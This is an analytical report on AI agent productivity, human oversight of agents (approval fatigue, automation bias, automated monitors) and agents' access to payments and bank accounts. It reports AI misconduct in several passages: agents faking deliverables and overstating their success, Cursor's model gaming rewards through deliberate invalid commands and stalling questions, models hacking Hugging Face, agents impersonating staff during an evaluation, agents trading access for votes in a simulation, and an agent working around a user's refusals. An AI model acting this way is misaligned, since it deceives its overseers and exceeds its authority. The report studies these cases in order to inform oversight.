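Results in firms are closest to what the manufacturer wants to know, because they include the review, rework and coordination that tests leave out. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), as described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

A rough calculation shows how such a large gain can shrink. Suppose coding takes up a share s of the work behind each release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else stays the same. Output then rises by a factor of

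1 / (1 − s + s/2.8).

This equals 1.3 when s is about 36%. The figures would therefore fit if coding were a little over a third of the job and design, testing and review were no faster than before. The calculation is only illustrative, since 180% is the largest increase in the study rather than the average.

People can cite the gap between 180% and 30% to argue for giving agents wider permissions. If code is piling up while it waits for a human to approve each release, removing her approval may seem like the way to get the remaining gain. That might increase the number of releases, but if extra releases haven't brought extra downloads, it isn't clear that users would benefit. Her review may also be keeping faulty software from reaching them.

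McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found a similar gap in company accounts. Among firms with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%. Agents may still be useful, since a count of firms with any effect would miss growth in the size of the effect, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that earlier technologies, such as electricity, took years or decades to spread through the economy. But the figures suggest that many firms are expanding agents' work because of gains they expect but can't yet find in their accounts.

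Developers can see how customers use their agents, but not what happens to the work afterwards. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The estimated value of an average session, based on what a freelancer would charge for the work, rose 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic used a model to classify from the transcripts whether each session had succeeded.

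The success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. When the user knew the subject at least moderately well, 91–92% of sessions were at least partly successful. Only 28–33% were successful when Anthropic also required firm evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests or saved code that matched the task. Anthropic couldn't observe whether anyone later used the code. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, so the successes came from people and agents working together and are weak evidence for letting agents work alone.

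### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic has also published figures on its own use of Claude. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence must come from inside the companies that develop AI. That is probably right, but it means outsiders have to rely on companies with a stake in the results.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype measure called the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can do most of a task itself after a person gives it a broad instruction and supervises. Anthropic examined internal records, including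 Slack messages, and found that the share of its AI research and development at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, a range that includes close collaboration with a human, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that language models used as evaluators recognise and favour their own output, so the choice of rater matters. If Anthropic gave outsiders access, they could easily have people or a rival's model rate a sample of the same records. Anthropic plans to embed third-party evaluators, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and have them monitor measures like this one.

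The index has a more basic limit that independent raters wouldn't remove, which is that it records who does the work and not how good the work is. If Anthropic's staff delegated twice as many tasks next month and the results were worse, the index would still rise. It is a fine measure of how much autonomy Claude has received, but using it to argue that Claude should receive more would be circular, since each new grant would raise the number used to justify the next one.

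Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But it's hard to convert a share of work into a speed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, disputes an earlier Anthropic estimate that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one the company observed. The Redwood author guesses that making staff work about five times as fast would be enough. If he's right, staff working four times as fast would have brought Anthropic close to doubling its pace, so he doubts that the fourfold gain means they really work that fast.

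Anthropic's monitoring figures bear more directly on whether agents use authority safely. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 of the over one billion decisions made that month. The low rate is encouraging only if the monitor catches most bad actions, because, like the purchasing manager's clean record, it counts only the errors that the reviewer noticed.

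### Who gains from a favourable result?

Developers gain most directly from evidence that agents are useful, because a customer who delegates more work to an agent usually pays for more use of the model. That incentive doesn't mean they falsify results. OpenAI published a test on which Anthropic's model scored highest, and Anthropic described its shop's failures in some detail. Developers' influence on the evidence is easier to see in what they choose to measure.

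IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI claimed GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on the partial-credit score of Agents' Last Exam. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model took over. Using partial credit and comparing scores from different sets of tasks may both be fair, but a buyer who wants finished work would look at the pass rate first.

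The people who build tests have interests that don't always favour high scores. Scale AI and Snorkel AI sell data and evaluation services to developers, who are more likely to want these services if current models still fail. The Center for AI Safety campaigns on the risks of AI, and a rapid rise in automation supports its case for urgency. A low score from these organisations therefore deserves some of the same scrutiny as a high one from OpenAI.

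Inside the manufacturer, the person with the most to gain may be a manager who has promised to cut purchasing costs by a fifth. She can meet that target as soon as employees stop reviewing orders, but the cost of a bad supplier may appear a year later in another department's budget. If she also chooses how to judge the agent, she'll be tempted to count orders processed per hour. The manufacturer could reduce this problem by having its finance department choose, before the trial begins, a measure that includes returns, disputes and late deliveries.

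### The agent's case for itself

The agent usually writes the reports that people use to judge it, and some of those reports are wrong. In one Remote Labor Index project, a client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic images rendered from it. The Center for AI Safety found that GPT-5.5 made a crude, malformed model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that only looked like a rendering of it. Anyone who checked the picture without opening the model could have accepted the work. The Center also found that agents tended to be too optimistic about their own output, and that adding a second agent to criticise that output improved the results. Patwardhan and colleagues saw a simpler version of the problem in GDPval, where Gemini and Grok often promised files and didn't provide them.

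None of this proves that an agent intended to deceive anyone. A model that has learned to produce work people approve of may produce failures that look like successes without any plan to gain authority. Intended or not, if the agent tells the manufacturer that a cancelled order was delivered, its apparent error rate falls, and the calculation from the purchasing example then favours a wider permission.

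*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The study didn't test requests for wider permissions, and a purchasing manager who knows her suppliers may be harder to persuade than a stranger considering a donation. Still, the result is a good reason to discount how convincing an agent's argument sounds, and one reason not to let evidence produced by an agent set that agent's upper limit.

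Most requests for access are ordinary. For example, an agent that can't open a supplier's price list will ask for the password, and would be less useful if it didn't. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code use, 12% of the agent's pauses were to request missing credentials or access and another 11% to get approval before acting, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

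An agent would be lobbying strategically if it selected what it tells people in order to gain more authority than its task requires. For instance, it might describe its successes and omit its failures just before a budget review. One way a manager can distinguish this from a request for access the task requires is to offer something narrower. If the agent needs a price list, a copy should be as useful to it as the password. If it keeps arguing for the password, the manager has reason to look more closely, although the agent may simply expect to need the next list too.

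There seems to be no public, documented case of a deployed agent lobbying people for wider authority in this sense. The nearest evidence comes from experiments. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, placed groups of six agents in simulated worlds for 25 days, with three paid tasks a day to share. In some worlds, the agents elected one member to assign the tasks. Nobody told them how to campaign, but across six such worlds they promised access to work ten times and traded votes for access three times. In the six worlds where the winner held only the title and the system assigned tasks at random, the agents made no such promises or trades.

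Agents can bargain for access when their setting makes it valuable and gives someone the power to grant it. But the agents in this experiment were bargaining with each other, in a world designed with elections and scarce work. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a purchasing agent would try to win its manager's favor.

Agents have also obtained or sought access by means other than proving useful. Ghaffary notes that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face's systems. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an incident report on three events in October 2026, in which agents probed Epoch's website and impersonated staff during another organisation's alignment evaluation. These agents were trying to get around a restriction or deceive someone about who they were. None is known to have argued that its usefulness had earned it more authority.

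The lack of a documented case of lobbying is only modestly reassuring, because lobbying would be hard to recognise. A single request from an agent seeking authority for its own sake could look exactly like one of the 12% of pauses in Claude Code. To tell the difference, the manufacturer would have to compare many requests over several months with what each job needed, and check the agent's account of its successes against records the agent didn't write, such as bank statements, delivery receipts and complaints from suppliers.

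## Do people supervise agents less as they come to rely on them?

Comparing an agent's requests with what each job needed only works if someone at the manufacturer keeps doing it. Most of the evidence on whether people keep checking comes from coding agents, because software engineers were the first to use agents at scale. It shows fairly clearly that people approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience, but it's less clear that they supervise less, since some replace approval with other ways of monitoring the agent.

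### What Anthropic found in its usage data

The main study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), uses two data sources. The first is the company's public API, through which other companies build products on Claude. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) from thousands of customers, but couldn't link them into sessions. The second is Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, but this is a single product that people use overwhelmingly for software work.

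A "turn" in Claude Code lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Under full auto-approval, the agent doesn't ask before each action.

| Measure | Newer users, or earlier date | Experienced users, or later date |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |
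| Longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Under 25 minutes (autumn 2025) | Over 45 minutes (early January 2026) |
| Human interventions per session, Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

Users both auto-approve and interrupt more as they gain experience. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In the API data, a human had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

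The growth in turn length was limited to the longest one in a thousand turns, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that this was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If so, changes in the user base could also have contributed to the earlier growth.

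### Deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. It infers this mainly from the fact that the longest turns grew smoothly. If capability alone determined how long the agent worked, turn length should have jumped whenever Anthropic released a better model. Anthropic also points to its own staff, whose success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December while they intervened less.

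The smooth growth suggests that something besides new models contributed. But Anthropic lists several possible causes, including more ambitious tasks and product improvements, and these needn't involve unused capability. The staff figures are weaker evidence for an overhang because models improved over those months. Staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help, and the gap between what it could do and what they let it do may not have changed.

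Anthropic also compares its figures with those of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate, whereas the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because METR's figure is the time a human would need and the model may work much faster. A 50% success rate is also far below what most deployers would accept. The manufacturer wouldn't let its purchasing agent place orders alone if half of them went wrong, and that caution would be counted as overhang in this comparison.

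When usefulness is the argument for granting autonomy, the word "overhang" makes unused autonomy sound like waste, even where the harm from extra errors would outweigh the value of the extra work.

### Trust, habit or different users

The rise in auto-approval could mean that users correctly learned when the agent is reliable. It could also mean that they got used to clicking approve, or that the experienced users are a different set of people from the new ones.

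The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study averaged about five a day. If half of all new users auto-approved 40% of their sessions and the other half never did, the average would be 20%. If only the first half used the product heavily enough to reach 750 sessions, the average would rise to 40% without anyone changing their behavior. This example is invented, but it produces almost exactly the rise that Anthropic reports.

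Product design is another possible cause. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval of every action unless the user changed the setting, so part of the rise may come from people discovering the setting. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a mode in which an automated check reviews each action in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in that mode since 14 August, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another default. If Anthropic repeated its study today, it would find many people running the agent without approvals because that is the default, not because they chose to.

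The interruption rate is better evidence that experienced users stay alert, but users also interrupt for other reasons. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway. Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. When Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32% were users supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

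Anthropic counts interruptions per turn, but turns vary in length. In its later study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that one prompt from a novice at the task set off about five actions, compared with about 12 for an expert. If new and experienced users of Claude Code averaged those same numbers of actions per turn, new users would interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users once per 133. Experienced users would then interrupt more turns but a smaller share of the agent's actions. This is only an illustration, because expertise at a task isn't the same as experience with the product.

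The February study didn't measure how many bad actions users let through, or whether that number rises as they relax their supervision, so it can't show whether their trust is justified or just habit.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in care when a person must approve many similar requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle such requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

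Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. When asked how they handle requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Time, fatigue or too much information leads 42.1% to sometimes skip the agent's account of its reasoning. One interviewee said that with three hours left to deliver something, they wouldn't read anything and would ship the result if it worked when tested. Another said that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of a faster tool.

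The same survey suggests that people sensibly match their attention to risk to some extent. Of the respondents, 76.6% check more carefully when an action would write or delete files or raise the agent's privileges, 82.2% are more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, and 31.8% watch less closely once the agent has proved reliable. However, the respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, and many came through professional contacts and social media.

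Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. A system that adjusted the purchasing agent's authority according to past approvals could expand it because the manager had approved requests out of tiredness.

Anthropic has since tested how often people miss dangerous commands, and it reported the results in the August post that announced the new default. In the study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

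These figures are much lower than the survey answers suggest, but they come from a company explaining why it had moved users away from manual approval. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose. Some of the drop from 17% to 5% may reflect who reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get there sooner. Even if people working on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss most of them.

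If the manager catches 80% of the purchasing agent's errors, as assumed earlier, a $2 review of an order under $500 pays for itself when the error rate is above 1.25%. If she caught only 13.6%, the error rate would have to be above about 7.4%, and if she caught 5%, it would have to be above 20%.

Besides fatigue, another problem is that many prompts give users little information about what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. Since the sample includes only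 cases where something went wrong, it can't show how often approval fails.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. It also warns that an "always allow" button reduces fatigue by silently widening what the user trusts.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This suggests that people think harder when they can understand the question and have a stake in the answer. The two rates aren't directly comparable, though, because most permission prompts are for harmless commands and someone may reject a good plan just to adjust it.

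### Automation bias and loss of skill

People may accept a clear request too easily even when they are well rested and have few others to review. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots followed faulty prompts or missed problems that the system had failed to flag. Error rates reached about 55%, even though the pilots had enough information to catch the mistake.

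The article also argues that overseers lose the ability to judge work when an AI system does it for them, because people keep that ability by doing the work. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. A purchasing manager who hasn't negotiated with a supplier for two years may read every order and still miss a price that is too high. Rest breaks would help with fatigue, but to keep her skill she would need to continue placing some orders herself.

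### The oversight feedback loop

Weak review affects the work under review, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that it could also make later versions of the agent harder to supervise. Mitchell and Ghosh also co-wrote the paper opposing fully autonomous agents. The argument in the 2026 paper has five steps, some better supported than others.

| Step | Evidence |
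|---|---|
| People who face many requests review them less carefully | Measured, mostly among programmers |
| Their approvals become a poorer guide to quality | Follows arithmetically from the first step |
| Developers train agents on users' responses | Documented at one company |
| Training rewards output that wins approval, whether or not it is better | Tested, but the results are in dispute |
| That output makes careful review less likely still | Argued, not measured |

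Approvals carry less information when the reviewer catches fewer errors. Suppose 10% of the purchasing agent's orders are faulty and the manager approves all the good ones. If she catches 80% of the faulty orders, about 2% of the orders she approves are faulty. If she catches only 5%, the share rises to about 9.5%, close to the 10% that would result from approving everything. A developer who counted her approvals as successes would then train the agent on many failures.

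*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model by converting users' responses to each version into rewards. Cursor can release an updated version about every five hours. The model found ways to game the rewards. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed its training.

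Neither trick depended on a tired reviewer, so Cursor's experience supports the third step more than the fourth. Composer's questions came from a quirk in its rewards, so frequent questions alone don't show that a model has a sense of its own uncertainty. This complicates Anthropic's finding that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, though it allows that some of the questions may be unnecessary.

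Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than on a benchmark, because real users who want to get something done are less forgiving. That is plausible for code that crashes, but much less plausible for a fault in work that the user approves without reading.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested the fourth step more directly. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. It found that after training, people approved more of the model's answers, even though the answers were no more likely to be correct. Evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on one question-answering test and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming.

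But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to game. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They also point out that the reward in the programming task came from passing the two easiest tests for each problem, so that part of the study didn't train on human approval. They don't question the general idea that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. The fourth step therefore remains plausible but has little solid experimental support.

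Mitchell and colleagues reasonably call the loop "potential". They propose testing its last step by recording whether an agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as its overseer shows signs of fatigue. Without waiting for the result, a developer could weaken the loop by independently checking a sample of approved work before training on the approvals.

### Is being able to intervene enough?

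Anthropic responds to worries about falling approval rates by arguing that good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters" and doesn't require people to approve every action. It advises against rules requiring such approval, because they would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

The evidence on fatigue supports Anthropic's criticism of requiring human approval for every action. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) similarly concludes that sending every action to a human can be less safe than sending fewer, though it relies on a model of tiring reviewers rather than a study of real ones. Suppose four of the purchasing agent's 100 daily orders are faulty. If the manager reviews all 100 and catches 10% of the faulty ones, she stops an average of 0.4 a day. If a filter sends her only the 20 it rates riskiest, including three of the faulty ones, and she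 catches half of the faulty orders she sees, she stops an average of 1.5. These catch rates are invented, and the advantage disappears if the filter misses too many faulty orders.

Even if approval works badly, monitoring doesn't necessarily work well. To intervene when it matters, a person has to notice the problem in time and understand it, and the agent has to stop. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, but 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. One interviewee said it was impossible to see what an agent's sub-agents were doing. Another refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting those refusals.

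When people should review an agent's actions depends on the work. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise, since people can test and review code before releasing it. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in its API sample appeared irreversible, but that was about 8,000 calls. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when they involve high-stakes changes to live systems.

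The World Economic Forum article argues that a rule can guarantee that a person is able to intervene, but not that they can tell when they should. In response to the suggestion that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues argue that someone using a search engine only has to evaluate a document, while an agent's overseer has to follow a plan as the agent carries it out. The rising interruption rate is some evidence that people do adapt, but it can't show whether they step in at the right moments.

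*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared rules that users wrote in advance with approval of each action and with automated review, in a simulated day of agent work. Salerno and colleagues report that, among 113 participants, the user-written rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Most participants' rules told the agent to ask, so people still had to make the decisions during the work, and they explicitly approved most of the overreach.

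Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a monitoring figure comparable to the 13.6% for approval prompts. It could get one by planting a harmful action in sessions that run on auto-approval and counting how many users stop it before it takes effect. Mitchell and colleagues recommend running such tests routinely and giving overseers who miss the planted error a break or retraining. The manufacturer could extend its approval-queue test to monitoring by placing a fake order that its supplier has agreed to ignore and checking whether the manager cancels it before the parts would have shipped.

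## How are agents being given power over money?

A payment may be impossible to recover seconds after an agent sends it. How much an agent can lose depends largely on how its owner connects it to an account. The table lists the five main ways to do this, ordered by how much they let the agent do without asking.

| Form of access | What the agent can do alone | What limits the loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
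| Read-only data | See balances and transactions | The connection can't move money | Budgeting help from a personal agent |
| Purchases approved one by one | Find goods and prepare the order | The owner's approval of each purchase | ChatGPT Wallet at its launch |
| Mandate | Buy anything that fits terms set in advance | Limits on amount, category and time | Planned for ChatGPT Wallet |
| Funded wallet or account | Spend or trade the money in it | The balance, and any caps | Coinbase for Agents |
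| The owner's login | Almost anything the owner can do online | Only the limits that apply to the owner | An agent with a bank password |

The order reflects the kind of authority, not the amount of money at risk. An owner could lose more through a mandate to spend $50,000 than through a wallet holding $100.

### Read-only access and purchases approved one by one

Meta's personal agent, Muse, reads its users' bank data through services like Plaid, which passes it from banks to apps. According to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026), users often either give Plaid their bank login or give it access through the bank's portal. The portal is safer because no outside company holds the password. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Google and Anthropic have also introduced read-only financial tools.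 An agent with read-only access can still leak data or give bad advice, but the advice can cost customers money only if they act on it.

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI announced on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, lets an agent pay as well. It works inside "dots", OpenAI's personal agents. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* and CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* describe how a purchase works:

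1. The user adds a card once.
2. The agent finds the goods and shows her the merchant, the items, the total and the card it will charge.
3. She approves with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check, which also creates a record of what she authorised.
4. The payment network issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date.
5. The merchant processes the token like any other card number, and the charge lands on the real card. The bank and the network can still decline it.
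6. The merchant confirms the order. Until then, the user has approved a payment but may not have bought anything.

Only the payment system can match the token to the real card. Neither the agent nor the merchant sees the card number, so a hacked agent can't leak it. Anews' *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Wallet to enable purchases through AI agents* (2026) describes the tokens as specific to one transaction. OpenAI's earlier payment feature, Instant Checkout, used tokens that worked only for set amounts and merchants, according to The Mobile Indian. A thief who copied a token limited to an $85 purchase at one shoe store couldn't use it to buy a $900 phone elsewhere.

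A token does not stop an agent from picking the wrong shoes. The law firm ENSafrica, in *When AI Picks Up The Tab* (2026), distinguishes authenticating a customer from establishing what she authorised. A face scan is good evidence that she was present but weak evidence that she read the list of items.

Visa expects people to approve most agent purchases themselves at first. Its product chief, Jack Forestell, told Fortune (2026) that trust will take time, and asked readers to imagine approving purchases a thousand times. If a user read every order and found no mistakes in a thousand, the rule of three would put the agent's error rate below 0.3%. But Anthropic's paid testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts, so a user who has approved a thousand purchases may have learned very little about the agent.

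Wagman, the founder of Integria AI, argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) that user approval of every purchase won't last and shouldn't. She compares an agent that needs approval to a faster checkout button. That seems too dismissive for ordinary shopping, where approval takes little time. Suppose a face scan and a glance at the order take 20 seconds, worth about 10 cents of the user's time, and catch half of the agent's mistakes. If a wrong purchase costs the user $30, approval is worthwhile when the agent errs on more than one purchase in 150. Her argument is stronger where a delay could cost the user money, for instance if cheap train tickets go on sale while the user is asleep.

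For now, merchants may cause more failed purchases than users do. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some websites may unintentionally block its agents and that fraud systems may flag legitimate orders. OpenAI asks merchants to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method for verifying signed requests from bots. The signature helps a shop identify whose agent is placing the order, but the shop still has to decide whether to sell to it.

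### Approval in advance

OpenAI expects that users will eventually approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, category or time. This kind of approval is a mandate, which covers a class of actions instead of each one separately. BGR's *AI Agents Like ChatGPT Will Soon Shop For You* describes a similar design that Mastercard announced in 2025, with purchase limits, permitted categories and a biometric check for purchases that look unfamiliar. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that Visa and OpenAI have also discussed letting coding agents buy computing services within set limits. This would bring agents closer to paying for their own operation.

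A mandate has to be hard to forge or alter to be useful in a dispute, so Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses cryptographic signatures. The user's device generally signs the terms, such as "bolts, up to $499 an order, until 31 December", with a secret key it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the terms came from that device and haven't changed since. A merchant or payment provider can then refuse an order from the agent if it doesn't match the signed terms.

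Suppose the manufacturer signs a mandate that lets its purchasing agent spend up to $499 per order and $2,000 per week for 13 weeks. The agent can then spend at most $26,000 in total, however many orders it places.

Wagman gives an example of mistakes that such limits don't prevent. A user asks an agent to book a family holiday within a $5,000 budget. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that removes the checked bags. Every payment is within budget, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered. Wagman concludes that mandates should also record the user's priorities and when the agent must ask the user, such as before buying anything nonrefundable.

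That would help, but only with problems the user thinks of beforehand. A payment provider could check the flight dates if the mandate included them, and the hotel's location if the user had specified a distance. Few people would think to write a clause about an airline's agent trading away their bags. For unfamiliar purchases, checking the finished itinerary may be easier than writing a mandate that anticipates every problem. Mandates suit repeat purchases better, because the buyer already knows what tends to go wrong.

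### Accounts an agent can draw on

An agent may also get an account to spend or trade from. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched Coinbase for Agents in June 2026. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) describes three controls that Coinbase added in November. The owner can limit the size of each trade and cap the total the agent trades in 24 hours. The owner can also set an "auto-stop", which halts the agent's trading once the portfolio has lost a chosen percentage. Trading then stays off until the owner turns it back on.

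The controls cover different failures. Suppose the owner of a $10,000 portfolio sets a $500 limit per trade, a $2,000 daily cap and an auto-stop at a 10% loss. The per-trade limit prevents one huge mistake but allows any number of small ones. The daily cap limits how fast those add up. If the agent trades the full $2,000 every day and loses 5% of it, it would lose $100 a day, or $3,000 in a 30-day month, but the auto-stop would halt it after ten days, when its losses reached $1,000.

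But the auto-stop responds to the value of the portfolio, which depends on the market as well as the agent's trades. If rising prices added $100 a day to the owner's other holdings, the agent could keep losing $100 a day without triggering it. In a falling market, the auto-stop might halt an agent that had done nothing wrong. Halting the agent doesn't sell the holdings, so a portfolio that has fallen to $9,000 can keep falling, and the agent can no longer sell to limit the damage.

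Even so, unlike most grants of authority, the auto-stop withdraws permission automatically when results are bad, and a human must decide to restore it. The manufacturer could copy this by suspending its agent's ordering whenever returns and disputes exceed, say, 2% of orders, and allowing only the finance department to turn it back on.

Robinhood, a brokerage, keeps the money for its agentic accounts separate from the customer's other funds. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, these accounts also have limits and a kill switch, but the customer bears the risk. Keeping the money separate is useful because an account balance is a simpler limit than a spending rule. Customers would be wise to put in no more than they can afford to lose and to turn off automatic top-ups.

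### The banks' dispute over customers' logins

An agent gets the widest access when a customer gives it her bank password and it logs in as her, which requires no new technology. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* explains that the bank's systems then can't distinguish the agent from the customer. The agent has all of her permissions and no limits of its own, and there is no separate record of what it did.

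On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank wouldn't let outside agents act inside customer accounts. Three days later, Citigroup said it barred outside agents from logging in or making transactions, and the brokerage Charles Schwab said it was blocking them. All three companies still permit read-only access or are developing it.

On 22 October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that major banks were detecting unauthorised agents inside customer accounts, and that some agents appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Her unnamed sources said that some agents had contacted bank call centres. She named Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo among the banks trying to contain the risk. Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, she reported, and Bank of America was restricting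 them.

Reuters could confirm only part of this. *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (Nair, Basil and colleagues) cited two people familiar with the matter who said that major banks were blocking agents, but attributed the claim about independent action to Axios alone. A person familiar with Morgan Stanley told Reuters that the bank hadn't seen any rogue agents. A banking industry source said that banks can't call a transaction unauthorised if the customer shared her login.

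Mills later described the activity in milder terms, telling CBS News in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that the agents weren't hacking accounts or draining funds, but were largely following users' instructions without the bank's permission. In one example of an action no user had approved, an agent called a bank with a complaint. An agent told to sort out a disputed fee could easily make such a call as part of that task. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* notes that neither Axios nor Reuters confirmed that any customer had lost money.

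So there is good evidence that customers shared passwords with agents and that banks objected, but little evidence that agents defied their owners. The number of attempts also seems small. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that Schwab blocks "tens and twenties" each week, according to its chief executive, Rick Wurster. That count covers only the agents Schwab recognised, and an agent with the right password can look just like a customer.

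### Why banks prefer read-only access

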